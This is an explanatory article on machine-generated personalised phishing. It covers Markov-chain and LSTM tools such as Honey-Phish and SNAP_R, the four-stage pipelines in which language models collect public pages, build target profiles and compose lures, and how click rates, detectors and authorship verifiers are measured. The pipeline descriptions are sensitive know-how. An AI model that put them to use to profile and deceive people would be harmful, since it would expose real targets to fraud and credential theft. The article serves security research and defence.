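# Machine-generated personalised phishing: how Markov chains and language models write lures, how well the lures work, and how they are detected

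## What is a personalised lure, and how is its success measured?

Phishing means sending a deceptive message to get the recipient to click, disclose something or pay. It is one of the main ways attackers get into an organisation's computers. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Anti-Phishing Working Group recorded just over a million attacks in the first quarter of 2025. In the simplest kind, the attacker sends the same text to a great many addresses and hopes that a few people will be busy or tired enough to respond. In spear phishing, the attacker writes to one person and uses facts about that person.

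For most of the history of email, only people could write personalised lures, but text generators can now write them too. Researchers tried this on Twitter in 2016 with Markov chains, programs that pick each word using only the previous word or few words. The generators of 2026 are language models, neural networks that predict the next piece of text from all the text before it, within a length limit.

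A lure is the text of a deceptive message. In *SoK*, a survey of 56 papers on machine-generated phishing, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) break a lure into a pretext (the invented situation that gives the recipient a reason to act), a requested action, persuasive cues such as a deadline, and the link or other means of taking that action.

Ines, a fictional botanist, works at a regional museum. She posts publicly about cataloguing a fern collection with a colleague, Tomas, and the museum's website gives her job title. A generic lure goes to Ines and the rest of its 200,000 recipients with the pretext that their mailbox is nearly full, which could be true of anybody. In a personalised lure, the pretext is that Tomas has put a corrected fern catalogue online and wants her to check it, which makes sense only for Ines. Both lures lead to the same fake sign-in page, but to write the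 personalised one, someone first had to find out about the ferns and Tomas and collect those facts in a short summary called a target profile.

In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of personalisation: little or none; knowledge of where a person works or studies and in what field; and knowledge of current projects, interests and acquaintances. The fern lure belongs in the top level. By their account, most earlier studies stopped at the middle level, so "personalised" can mean much less in one paper than in another. Francia and colleagues instead use four levels, defined by the information the generator received, which can differ from the information it put in the message.

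### Reach against tailoring

Attackers used to have to choose between reaching many recipients and writing a good pretext. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* explains this trade-off in economic terms. A scalable attack costs almost the same however many users the attacker goes after, while a targeted attack takes effort for each user.

A lure is profitable when its chance of success multiplied by the value of a success exceeds its cost. A generic lure costs almost nothing, so one success in a hundred thousand may be enough. Suppose (the figures are invented) that researching Ines and writing to her takes half an hour, which the attacker values at 15 dollars, and that one such lure in twenty works. Each success must then bring in 300 dollars to cover the attacker's time, and one person can get through only sixteen targets in an eight-hour day. The attacker therefore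 needs victims who are worth much more than average and can be identified in advance, which rules out nearly everybody. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of dogs' names. Knowing one may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the names are worth.

A language model with web access saves most of that half hour. Heiding and colleagues' tool searched for information about a target, usually stopped after two to five sources, compiled the profile and wrote the email. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues used email addresses as search queries to gather personal information for an experiment with 7,700 participants.

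Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, an essay on the same line of research as the Heiding study, concludes that full automation brings the cost of a personalised attack down to that of mass mail. That seems right for reading about the target and writing the lure. The attacker still has to deliver the message, host a believable page and turn a stolen password into money, and cheap text helps little with any of these. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, pointed out that attackers also have false positives, people they pursue who yield nothing. A generator makes it cheap to write to these people, but they still waste the time of any human who has to continue the fraud after the first reply.

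### Whose writing the generator imitates

A generator can imitate the target by picking up interests, and perhaps turns of phrase, from the target's posts, so that the message seems familiar. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* reports that a small amount of public activity per person was enough for the models to extract interests and write messages that mirrored the target's style.

A generator can also imitate someone the target trusts. Ines's posts then help only with the subject matter. To sound like Tomas, the generator needs samples of his writing, ideally messages to Ines, and most of these are in private mailboxes. An attacker who has broken into Tomas's account has them, but others may have only his name and whatever he has published.

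When a lure poses as a known sender, the defender can check whether it reads like that person's earlier emails. *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation* (2025) explores classifiers that do this separately for each sender. For one of its two sets of false emails, the researchers had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, rewrite 369 real emails in the style of the New York Times. This set tests whether a classifier can distinguish the sender's writing from newspaper-style prose, but not whether it can detect a good imitation of the sender, which is harder.

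### What studies count

Most of the evidence on lures comes from simulated phishing, harmless imitations that an organisation or research team sends to see how people react. Clicks are the easiest response to record, because each message can carry a link unique to its recipient. The click rate is the number of recipients who clicked divided by the number of messages delivered (or, in some studies, sent). Some studies record much more than clicks. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), a study inside a large organisation, also tracked opens, replies, attachments, data entry and reports to the security team.

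*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) uses logs of 192,840 simulated phishing emails that a large research university sent to its faculty and staff between 2016 and early 2020, before today's language models. Recipients opened 35.15% of the messages, clicked in 12.47%, entered credentials in 2.99% and reported 5.62%. The open and credential rates cover only some of the campaigns, so the denominators differ, and dividing the credential rate by the click rate doesn't give the share of clickers who gave up a password. Some employees also click, have second thoughts and report the same message, so the click and report rates overlap.

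Opens are probably the worst of these measures. The usual way to count them is with a small remote picture that loads when the recipient views the email, but many mail programs block it. In *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023), 26% of participants clicked the link in the first exercise, so at least that many must have opened the email, yet the researchers could confirm that the picture had loaded for only 6%.

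Entering data is closer to real harm than clicking, and 17% of participants in that company did so, about two-thirds of those who clicked. But a suspicious employee can type nonsense into a sign-in page, and the company in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) did not record whether its employees' credentials were valid, for data-protection reasons. Counting data entry also misses any lure that asks for a reply or a payment.

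Stated intention is what people say they would do. Francia and colleagues asked 180 working adults in the US to rate messages they knew were simulated phishing, and to choose between opening the link, investigating, deleting and reporting. Ignoring the message was not an option. This design let the team use a participant's actual coworker in a lure without deceiving anyone. However, the participants were already on their guard, and the team notes that their answers are not observed clicks.

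A click doesn't always lead to a compromise. With a lure like the one Ines received, the main harm comes when she types her password, and she may notice something wrong before then. *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations* draws on a large recent dataset from Pistachio, a company that sells phishing simulations. Over twelve months, 2,473,158 simulations went out on its platform. The findings are based on the 648 organisations with a complete record, which had 123,692 users. On their first simulation, 1.57% of these users gave away their credentials.

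Clicks peaked around the six-month stage, when the tests were hardest. Between then and the twelve-month stage, clicks fell by 27% and credential leaks by 41%, according to *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* (Pogorelec, 2026). These figures imply that leaks per click fell by about a fifth, which the click rate alone would not show. Reports fell by 19%, less than clicks did, and at twelve months users were reporting 1.8 messages for every one they clicked, up from 1.3 at three months.

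The trend is less reliable than an analysis by stage of 354,962 simulations might suggest. The groups at each stage only partly overlap, and users received more tests each at six months than before or after. Employees who repeatedly see the same templates learn to recognise them, so a falling click rate may be weak evidence of how they would respond to an unfamiliar attack. A company that sells training also has an interest in showing that click rates fall.

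A click rate also depends on who receives the lure. Pistachio found that 26.35% of users in one department clicked at least once over the year, compared with 41.31% in another department that received a nearly identical mix of easy and hard lures. At the university Hydari and colleagues studied, employees who had clicked in one campaign clicked in their next one 20.04% of the time, compared with 9.25% for those who had not. They attribute most of this persistence to stable differences between people. So a lure with a 30% click rate in one paper is not necessarily better than a lure with a 15% click rate in another. A comparison is useful when the lures go to randomly chosen groups from the same population.

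### Measuring a detector

A detector is a program that labels a message as phishing or harmless, or as the work of a machine or a person. For the phishing question, every result falls into one of four boxes. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model from 2024, rate how suspicious 381 emails were. Their published rates give these counts:

| | Flagged as phishing | Let through | Total |
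|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 353 | 10 | 363 |
| Harmless | 0 | 18 | 18 |

Recall is the share of phishing messages that the detector catches, here 353 of 363, or 97.25%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are phishing, here 353 of 353. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the detector flags, here 0 of 18.

Eighteen harmless emails are far too few to establish a false-positive rate of zero. A detector that wrongly flagged 15% of harmless mail would still classify all 18 correctly about one time in twenty. The perfect precision also overstates how well the detector would do in an ordinary inbox, because 95% of the test emails were phishing and precision drops when phishing is rare. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that this imbalance limits what they can claim about email filtering in general.

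False positives matter because people stop using a filter that loses their email. Herley says they make many promising detection technologies unworkable. Detectors differ widely in whether they tend to miss phishing or flag valid email. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) gave two language models the subject and body of 23,100 emails. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B labelled 1,190 phishing emails as valid and 29 valid emails as phishing. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro labelled 33 phishing emails as valid and 398 valid emails as phishing. The better choice depends on whether a missed attack or a lost invoice does more harm. Adding the sender, links and attachment names reduced Gemini's errors to 13 missed phishing emails and 215 wrongly flagged valid ones.

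### Is it phishing, and did a machine write it?

Whether a message is phishing and whether a machine wrote it are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers exist. Human experts wrote nine of the phishing emails in the Heiding test without help from a model. Language models also write a great deal of harmless text. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) attributes to them up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases by late 2024, and roughly 18% of the text in consumers' financial complaints. A filter that treated machine authorship as a sign of phishing would wrongly flag many honest companies and their customers.

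Something like this may already happen. In tests reported in Teesside University's *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails*, Yahoo blocked 90% of the phishing emails that GPT-4 had written, but also flagged 58–66% of the harmless AI-generated emails as spam. Outlook flagged none of the harmless emails but let through 96% of the phishing. Neither filter separated phishing from harmless emails very well, though the test used only 63 phishing emails, and Yahoo may have reacted to something other than the prose.

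A dataset can also confuse machine authorship with phishing. Of the 363 phishing emails in the Heiding test, 301 were AI-generated. If people wrote the 18 harmless ones, a program that flagged every machine-written email and nothing else would have scored 83% recall with no false positives. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) asked its models separately how likely an email was to be suspicious and how likely it was that an AI had created it. Toth and colleagues went further by removing the confusion from the data. They had a language model write six variants of each of 3,300 real emails, whether phishing, spam or valid, so machine authorship gives no hint of the right label.

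Heiding and colleagues argue that a high-quality phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intent. This is hard to dispute for the wording. If Tomas really put a corrected fern catalogue online, his email about it, written with or without a chatbot's help, could match the lure word for word. The argument does not extend to the address the message came from or the page it links to, which a detector can also examine.

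## How does a Markov chain imitate a person's posts?

A Markov chain imitates a person by counting which words follow which in that person's writing, then picking new words with the same frequencies. The simplest kind, a first-order chain, uses only the current word to pick the next:

P(next word | current word) = count(current word, then next word) ÷ count(current word)

The left side means "the probability of the next word, given the current word". Suppose a runner has published three posts:

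- the race starts at noon
- the race route is flat
- the club starts at dawn

"The" occurs three times, twice before "race" and once before "club". After "the", the chain therefore picks "race" with probability 2/3 and "club" with probability 1/3. The other words work the same way:

| Current word | Possible next words |
|---|---|
| the | race (2/3), club (1/3) |
| race | starts (1/2), route (1/2) |
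| club | starts (1) |
| starts | at (1) |
| at | noon (1/2), dawn (1/2) |
| route | is (1) |
| is | flat (1) |

All three posts begin with "the", so every generated post does too. The program picks the next word at random using these probabilities, moves to that word's row, and repeats this until it reaches a word that ended one of the posts. "The club starts at noon" has probability 1/3 × 1 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/6. The runner never wrote that sentence, and it is false, because the club starts at dawn. The chain has joined the start of one post to the end of another at "starts at", which both contain.

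This chain can produce only five sentences. Two-thirds of the time it reproduces one of the runner's own posts, and the rest of the time it writes that the club starts at noon or that the race starts at dawn. The table holds no information about what is true. The chain picks up the runner's vocabulary and short habitual phrases, which may be enough for a brief message from a stranger. *This AI Will Craft Tweets That You'll Never Know Are Spam* (Simonite, 2016) explained that a target might click because the message seems to come from someone with similar interests.

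### Longer contexts

A chain can also use the last two, three or more words, which makes the output much more fluent if there is plenty of text to count. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) reports the perplexity of models trained on 38 million words of the Wall Street Journal. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and is roughly the number of equally likely candidates for each next word. On other text from the same newspaper, it was 962 for a model that ignored context, 170 for one that used the previous word and 109 for one that used the previous two.

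Using more words of context can leave the chain unable to produce new sentences. For the runner's posts, a second word of context changes nothing, since "starts at" is still followed once by "noon" and once by "dawn". With a third word, "race starts at" is followed only by "noon" and "club starts at" only by "dawn", so the chain can only repeat the three posts.

Jurafsky and Martin show the same thing happening with Shakespeare, whose works run to 884,647 words. After "It cannot be", a chain with three words of context has only seven possible continuations, and it copied a phrase from *King John*. Two hundred posts of 15 words each contain only 3,000 words, about a three-hundredth as much. With so little text, a chain with a short context writes broken sentences, and lengthening the context makes it copy the person's own posts.

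### Honey-Phish

One early use of Markov chains in phishing was to help locate the phishers. *Where Do the Phishers Live?* (Gallagher, 2016) describes Honey-Phish, a system that replied to scam emails automatically. Each reply contained a unique link that collected data about the browser and location of whoever clicked it.

A Markov chain produces text that sounds like the text it was trained on, so Gallagher needed text that sounded like a promising victim. According to Hackaday's *Shmoocon 2016 Phishing for the Phishers* (2016), he first tried the script of *The Big Lebowski*, which isn't written in the first person, and old books from Project Gutenberg, whose English was too archaic. He settled on posts from Reddit's personal finance forum, where people describe their money troubles in the first person.

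Honey-Phish generated its replies without using the text of the emails it was answering. Gallagher considered adding each incoming message to the training text, but thought badly written scams might spoil the output. Honey-Phish had also joined the Democratic National Committee's mailing list to find scammers, and it replied to every mailing until the committee banned its address.

By the time of Gallagher's talk in January 2016, 41 email exchanges had produced two clicks, or 4.9%. Seymour and Tully, who built the next system, blamed the low click rate on the machine's English, which was noticeably different from a person's (*Weaponizing data science for social engineering*, 2016). This is plausible, since Gallagher acknowledges that some replies were incoherent, but nobody sent phishers human-written replies for comparison. With only two clicks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere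 from below 1% to about 16%.

Gallagher later counted 14 clicks in about 355 exchanges. He gives the rate as 3.38%, although 14 out of 355 is about 3.9%. That is low, but the recipients were fraudsters, who may be warier of links than most people. Seymour and Tully put the success rate of ordinary mass phishing at 5–14%, so Honey-Phish's first result was just below that range.

### SNAP_R

In August 2016, John Seymour and Philip Tully, data scientists at the security company ZeroFOX, presented SNAP_R (Social Network Automated Phishing with Reconnaissance) at the Black Hat security conference. SNAP_R used Twitter instead of email. *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media* (Seymour and Tully, 2018) describes their measurements more fully.

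SNAP_R sorted Twitter users by their public profiles and selected those who seemed valuable or likely to click. It then read their recent posts, wrote each of them a tweet containing a link, and posted it during the hour when that person was usually most active. It could not target users with private accounts, because it had no posts to read.

One of the tool's two ways of writing was a Markov chain trained on the target's recent posts. (The 2018 paper calls it a hidden Markov model, which is a different kind of model, but the 2016 documents describe an ordinary chain.) Training took seconds and worked in any language the target used. The slides for Seymour and Tully's Black Hat talk, *Weaponizing Data Science for Social Engineering*, also list the chain's weaknesses: it did badly with people who had posted little, repeated each user's posts too closely, and could bring up subjects that were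 long out of date.

The other generator was a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type of recurrent neural network. A recurrent network reads text one word at a time and keeps a set of numbers that summarises what it has read so far. An LSTM adds gates, which control how much of the summary to keep, replace or use at each step. A word near the start of a sentence can therefore influence the choice of the last word, whereas a first-order Markov chain chooses each word based only on the one before it.

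Seymour and Tully trained their LSTM on more than two million tweets. Training took five and a half days on a rented computer and cost about 86 dollars, at 65 cents an hour. They trained a single model for all targets, so it never learned any individual's style. To personalise a tweet, they gave the network a word that the target used often, leaving out common words such as "the", and the network continued from it. For Ines, the botanist who catalogues ferns, the word might well have been "fern". They also tried more complex ways of finding a topic, but counting words worked just as well.

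The Markov chain therefore reused the target's phrasing, while the LSTM took a topic from the target and used wording learned from other people's writing.

### Why tweets hid the faults

Neither generator wrote very well. Seymour and Tully's slides concede that the grammar was bad, and add that Twitter users did not care.

One reason was that tweets are short. Suppose each word a generator adds after the first has a 5% chance of turning the text into nonsense (the figure is invented). A 12-word tweet would then make sense 57% of the time, but a 120-word email would make sense only about once in 450 attempts. Twitter limited tweets to 140 characters in 2016, so SNAP_R's text could end before most such mistakes occurred.

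Twitter users were also used to messages from strangers, clipped grammar and shortened links that hid their destination. "You don't need to have perfect English or grammar," Tully told Simonite. Some targets replied that the link was broken and asked for it again, so they at least took the tweet seriously. An email from a colleague is much harder to imitate, because it usually has several sentences that must follow from one another and may refer to things that both people know.

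### Where the 30–66% comes from

In the main test, SNAP_R sent tweets containing links to 90 people who had used the hashtag #cat. Each link was unique to one target and led to Google's home page. Seymour and Tully reported that between 30% and 66% of the targets clicked.

The click rate is given as a range, from 30% to 66%, because Seymour and Tully could not be sure which visitors were human. Automated programs follow links on social media, for example to check them against blacklists, so all 90 links had visits after two days and a simple count would have given a click rate of 100%. Seymour and Tully therefore looked at where the visits came from. For 27 of the 90 links (30%), the record showed that the visitor had arrived through Twitter's own link service, and they took these visitors to be people. A further 36% came from individual countries where they thought such programs were unlikely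 to operate, which brings the total to 66%.

The lower figure has much better support, but 27 clicks from 90 people leaves a margin of error from about 21% to 41%, and the experiment was much smaller than the one Czybik and colleagues later ran. The Register's *Hackers unleash smart Twitter phishing tool that snags two in three users* (2016) put the upper figure in its headline. Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA Researchers Present Deep Sea Phishing Exercise*, also reporting from the conference, gave 30–35%.

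The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Seymour and Tully credited their success partly to highly personalised messages, but they did not send generic tweets to similar people at similar times for comparison. SNAP_R also selected its targets and timed its tweets. Tully told Infosecurity Magazine that the tool was designed to target only people likely to click, and click rates fell drastically without the scheduling, according to the 2018 paper. The targeting, the timing, the wording and Twitter itself could each have raised the click rate.

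Another Twitter experiment, *Phishing through social bots on Twitter* (2016), matched messages to interests without addressing individual users. Its eight bots each tweeted about one subject for four weeks and followed people who shared that interest. In the last two weeks, 437 users could have been phished. This figure is a count of users rather than a click rate, so it can't replace the missing control.

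Seymour and Tully instead compared their result with rates of 5–14% from earlier large-scale phishing, mostly by email. Those rates came from different people on a different medium, and some were not click rates. The range is still reasonable for email clicks, since university staff in Hydari and colleagues' logs clicked in about 12% of simulated phishing emails.

One source they cite, *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Bursztein, Benko and colleagues, 2014), is a Google study of 100 phishing forms hosted on the company's own service. On average, 13.7% of a form's views ended in a submission. This measures a later step than a click on a message, because the viewers had already reached the phishing page. The white paper's 45% figure for manual spear phishing is the submission rate of the most successful form in the same study. SNAP_R's lower figure, 30%, may well be high for a message from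 a stranger, but neither comparison shows how much of it came from personalisation.

The Markov chain's own performance is also unknown, because none of Seymour and Tully's three accounts of the experiment gives a separate click rate for it. Their 2018 paper presents the result as a success for the LSTM.

### The contest with a journalist

In July 2016, Thomas Fox-Brewster of Forbes competed against SNAP_R for two hours to see whether he could trick more users than the machine, measured by total clicks. SNAP_R won with 275 clicks to his 49 (*Who's Better At Phishing Twitter, Me Or Artificial Intelligence?*, Forbes, 2016).

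Comparing clicks per message gives a different result. Seymour and Tully report about 200 targets for the journalist in their slides but 129 in their 2018 paper, the same number as in Gizmodo's *Hackers Have Already Started to Weaponize Artificial Intelligence*.

| | Messages | Clicks | Clicks per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP_R | 819 | 275 | 34% |
| Journalist, 2018 paper | 129 | 49 | 38% |
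| Journalist, 2016 slides | about 200 | 49 | about 25% |

Gizmodo reported that the machine had a "substantially better conversion rate", but by Gizmodo's own numbers the journalist's rate was slightly higher. He sent only 129 messages, so the difference is too small to mean much. If that count is right, SNAP_R had the higher total because it sent more than six times as many messages. Twitter's limit on automated requests was the main thing that kept it from sending more.

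The 2018 paper labels these clicks as maximums, so they are comparable with the 66% in the earlier test, and far fewer people may have clicked. If the same proportion of visits were clearly human as in that test, SNAP_R's 34% would fall to about 15%. The tool ran without its scheduling feature during the contest, which may explain part of the drop from 66% to 34%.

Fox-Brewster's lures were largely generic. According to the slides, Fox-Brewster copied and pasted messages to different hashtags. He sent about one a minute, whereas Seymour told Simonite that spear phishing takes tens of minutes per target. By accident, the contest therefore came close to comparing personalised text with generic text on the same platform, which the main experiment did not do. The generic text did about as well per message. This comparison is not conclusive, because the generic tweets came from one journalist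 and went to a different set of users, and automated visits inflated both counts. Still, it suggests that much of SNAP_R's high click rate came from Twitter and its users, and that the tool mainly added speed.

### Writing whole emails

Longer messages were still difficult to generate in 2016. Mike Murray of the security company Lookout doubted that he could generate a really good phishing email when Google's email app could suggest only one-sentence replies. Researchers at the University of Houston tried two ways of generating whole emails before large language models made this much easier.

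The first was a grammar, a set of hand-written sentence patterns with gaps and lists of phrases to fill them. With the runner's posts, a pattern might be "the [event] starts at [time]", and its writer could make sure that the club was always paired with dawn. Baki, Verma and colleagues (2017), in *Scaling and Effectiveness of Email Masquerade Attacks*, used this method to generate emails meant to pass as someone else's, including Hillary Clinton's and Sarah Palin's, and tested them on people. Sentences from a grammar are coherent because a person has planned them, but that person must also write the rules.

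The second way was to let a network learn from examples. Das and Verma (2019), in *Automated email Generation for Targeted Attacks using Natural Language*, trained LSTMs on 603 genuine emails mixed with different amounts of phishing. As the share of phishing rose, the output contained more account warnings and requests to click, but it remained largely incoherent. More predictable word choice made the text repetitive, while more randomness introduced mistakes and nonsense. Das and Verma judged that Baki's emails had fewer problems with grammar and coherence than the LSTMs' emails.

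Simple detectors still had trouble with these garbled emails. Das and Verma tested three programs that classify an email by counting its words, using 100 genuine emails and 25 generated ones. The programs labelled 71%, 78% and 91% of the emails correctly. Two of the three did worse than labelling every email as genuine, which would have scored 80%. Word counts ignore word order, and a human reader would have noticed the garbled order first.

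In *Modeling Coherency in Generated Emails by Leveraging Deep Neural Learners*, Das and Verma (2020) then tried to make each sentence follow from the last. One network wrote several candidates for the next sentence. A second network predicted the next sentence's rough topic as a list of numbers, and the program chose the candidate closest to this prediction. They imagined an attacker who, as in the example of Tomas, had broken into someone's mailbox. They trained on inbox and sent mail from the Enron corpus, a public archive of 517,401 emails from the collapsed energy company.

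The second network kept the email on its subject but had no profile of the target, and SNAP_R's LSTM had only a topic word. A language model can take the whole profile as part of the text it continues.

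## How does a language model tailor a message to one person?

To tailor a message, a language model is given a profile of the target as text and generates the message as a continuation of it. Every word of the message therefore depends on the profile, which researchers call conditioning.

Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability that a model writes a particular message, given a profile, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

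P(message | profile) = P(token 1 | profile) × P(token 2 | profile, token 1) × P(token 3 | profile, token 1, token 2) × …

Suppose the model is writing to Ines, the botanist, and has reached "I have corrected the". Without a profile, it might give "fern" a probability of 0.00001 as the next word, since people correct invoices far more often, and "catalogue" a probability of 0.02 after "fern". With the fern catalogue in the profile, the two probabilities might be 0.2 and 0.6. (All four figures are invented.) The profile therefore raises the probability of "fern catalogue" from 0.0000002 to 0.12, making the phrase 600,000 times as likely.

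The profile changes only the model's input, so the same model can write to Ines and then to the next person on the list without further training. SNAP_R, by contrast, had to train a new Markov chain for each target. Each token also depends on all the earlier text, so a message that opens with Tomas's catalogue can still be about the catalogue five sentences later.

Conditioning also lets a language model take its subject from one document and its style from another, because the model learned English from other people's writing. A Markov chain built from Ines's posts can't separate the two. If "fern" often follows "the" in her posts, the chain's count reflects both her interests and her phrasing. The chain can't write about ferns the way Tomas would, or about invoices if Ines has never mentioned one. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested language models this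 way, giving each one five samples of a person's writing and a separate summary of what the new text should contain.

Nothing in the formula depends on whether the message is true. A model given only the fact that Ines catalogues ferns may add that the collection fills forty cabinets, because such a detail is likely in that kind of sentence. If the profile describes a different Ines, the model will write an equally fluent message tailored to the wrong person.

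### The emails to members of Parliament

Hazell (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*. Hazell collected the Wikipedia page of every British member of Parliament elected in 2019 and had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, turn the pages into short biographies. OpenAI's models then used the biographies to write a different email for each of more than 600 members.

Hazell also compared how three generations of OpenAI's models wrote to one member of Parliament. GPT-4, the newest of the three, made the most use of the facts about the member. It mentioned previous work abroad and a trade union family, while GPT-3.5 referred only vaguely to the member's experience and GPT-3 wrote an email that could have gone to anyone in Parliament. The comparison covers only one member, and Hazell concedes that parts of the emails sound exaggerated or contrived.

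Czybik and colleagues point out that Hazell did not send the emails, so nobody knows whether any Member of Parliament would have clicked. Members are also unusually easy to profile because each has a Wikipedia page that is clearly about the right person. An attacker who wants to write to Ines must first work out which of the many people called Ines she is.

### From public pages to a finished email

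Later systems started with less. Czybik and colleagues' system had only an email address for each target. The one that Heiding and colleagues built had a name, a workplace or university, and a field of work, according to an earlier account of their trial by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Both systems worked in roughly the same four stages:

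| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Possible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | An email address, or a name and workplace | The text of public pages | Nothing found; pages about a namesake |
| Profiling | The text of those pages | A short summary of work, interests and contacts | Two people merged; vague wording; invented facts |
| Choosing a sender | The profile and some invented identities | A sender with a reason to write | A sender with no plausible link to the target |
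| Composing | The profile and the sender | A subject line and message | Details lost; a change of subject; invented facts |

An attacker will often find no public information about a target. Czybik and colleagues found none linked to the addresses of 3,731 of the university's 7,741 employees (48%), so they could send these people only generic lures. The share of employees with no public information could well be higher at an ordinary company, because universities publish a lot about their staff.

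A web page about Ines also contains menus, legal notices and probably information about several of her colleagues. One model therefore picked out the passages about the target from each page, and another combined them into a profile. The first model had a length limit. Nearly 97% of the 20,050 pages fitted within it, and the system cut off the end of the rest.

The senders were made-up people at outside organisations, each with a job and a reason to contact university staff. A model chose the sender who best suited the profile, and this choice largely determined the pretext. Most of the emails were about conferences, collaborations, seminars or university administration.

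A model that composes the email can leave out most of the profile. Czybik and colleagues found that, at the median, only 17–18% of a profile's tokens reappeared in the email. They also compared the fifteen most frequent words in each profile with the fifteen most frequent in its email, excluding common words such as "the". In roughly two-thirds of cases, the two lists shared at most two words. Word counts miss paraphrases, such as "your work on plants" for "botanist", so they understate the profile's influence. Even so, an email can evidently take its topic from a profile and show few other traces of it.

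These models were small enough for the researchers to run on their own hardware. ChatGPT produced better profiles when they tried it on a few volunteers. Heiding and colleagues used larger commercial models from 2024, and judged that 71% of the resulting emails needed no changes and another 25% needed only small wording changes. The models of December 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes at every stage, but they would still be limited to the pages that exist about the target.

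### How accurate are the profiles?

Heiding and colleagues scored each profile on a three-point scale and rated 88% as correct and sufficient. Another 8% were about the right person but contained little useful information, and 4% described someone else.

The trial produced only 51 machine-written emails, so 4% is one or two people, and the true rate of mistaken identity could be above 10%. The researchers also did the scoring themselves, and they might not have noticed if the tool had found a different person with the same name in the same field.

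When they signed up, the participants stated where they worked or studied, and in what field. Heiding and colleagues say this helped the tool find the right person even when the name was common. An attacker who has only Ines's work address can guess that she works at the museum, but not that she is a botanist. The participants were also mostly students and researchers, who tend to leave information about themselves online. The 88% is therefore a good estimate for people whom an attacker already knows something about, but it is probably too high for people known only by their email addresses.

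An email address distinguishes people better than a name does because it belongs to one person, so Czybik and colleagues gave more weight to pages on which the target's address appeared. Some of their profiles still blended people with similar names. For example, if another Ines with the same surname makes bronze sculptures, a blended profile might describe a botanist who also exhibits sculpture, and an email that praised both her botany and her sculpture would confuse either woman.

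Invented facts are harder to count. The people who checked Czybik and colleagues' emails removed four and suspected that the model had made things up. But they were looking for offensive, harmful or controversial content, so they could have missed a false but harmless claim about someone's research. Heiding and colleagues' scale has no separate score for a profile that describes the right person but includes false information.

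An invented fact about the recipient is more likely to expose a lure than an invented pretext, which every lure has. Ines can't easily tell whether a conference she has never heard of exists, but she would notice at once if the email congratulated her on a book she had not written.

### Interests and style

Most of the machine-written lures that researchers have tested match the target's interests but do not imitate anyone's personal style. The profiles in Heiding and colleagues' trial listed projects, interests and colleagues. That trial and Czybik and colleagues' experiment used invented senders, so the recipients had no earlier emails from them to compare. Chen and colleagues' survey lists the goal of each generation method, and none is to write like a particular person. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* is an exception, because its models also mirrored the target's style.

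A stranger who invites Ines to a conference can write in any competent style. Style matters more if the sender impersonates Tomas. If he never writes more than two lines and always signs with his initial, three polished paragraphs under his name would look odd.

Baki and colleagues tested this kind of imitation in 2017. The rules of their email-generating grammar copied habits such as abbreviations and misspellings from real emails by Hillary Clinton and Sarah Palin. They showed 34 people, most of them students, six genuine emails by each politician with the names removed. Each participant judged eight more emails per politician, half of them generated.

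Participants were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. They accepted about 48% of the imitations of Palin as genuine but only 16% of her real emails, so six examples had evidently not taught them how she writes. Their low score is therefore weak evidence of the generator's skill. Tomas's colleagues may be harder to fool because they have had years to learn how he writes.

Baki and colleagues had also planted obvious faults, such as a recipient called Captain America, in six of the eight imitations. They report that the two imitations without such faults deceived 74% of participants, but their results for each question don't support this figure. 56% of participants recognised one of the two as fake and 44% recognised the other, so on average these emails fooled half.

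### What authorship programs make of the imitations

Recent studies mostly leave the judging to programs. An authorship verifier compares two texts and estimates whether the same person wrote both. Wang and colleagues applied verifiers to imitations of 400 ordinary writers. For each imitation, a model received a summary of something the person had really written, and the verifier compared the result with the original. The researchers tested six models with five samples of the person's writing, and four of the six with no samples at all. The verifiers accepted these shares of the imitations:

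| Kind of writing | With five samples | With no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Emails | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Forum posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% |

The 96–97% for emails is less alarming than it looks, because the verifiers accepted 85% of the emails even when the model had seen none of the supposed author's writing. Each imitation covered the same topics as the original, and the verifiers seem to have relied heavily on that.

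The samples did help. In another test, a program had to pick the author of each email from 150 people. The right person was among its top five choices about 28% of the time without samples and about 60% of the time with them. Using ten samples instead of two made little further difference.

Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, kept subject matter from helping the imitations. They had GPT-4o rewrite one person's emails in the style of other people, and did the same with text messages and tweets, so the content was the same for every target and came from none of them. Six verification methods mostly rejected the imitations, though they were least confident about the emails. Detailed instructions about style worked no better overall than a single sentence asking for an imitation.

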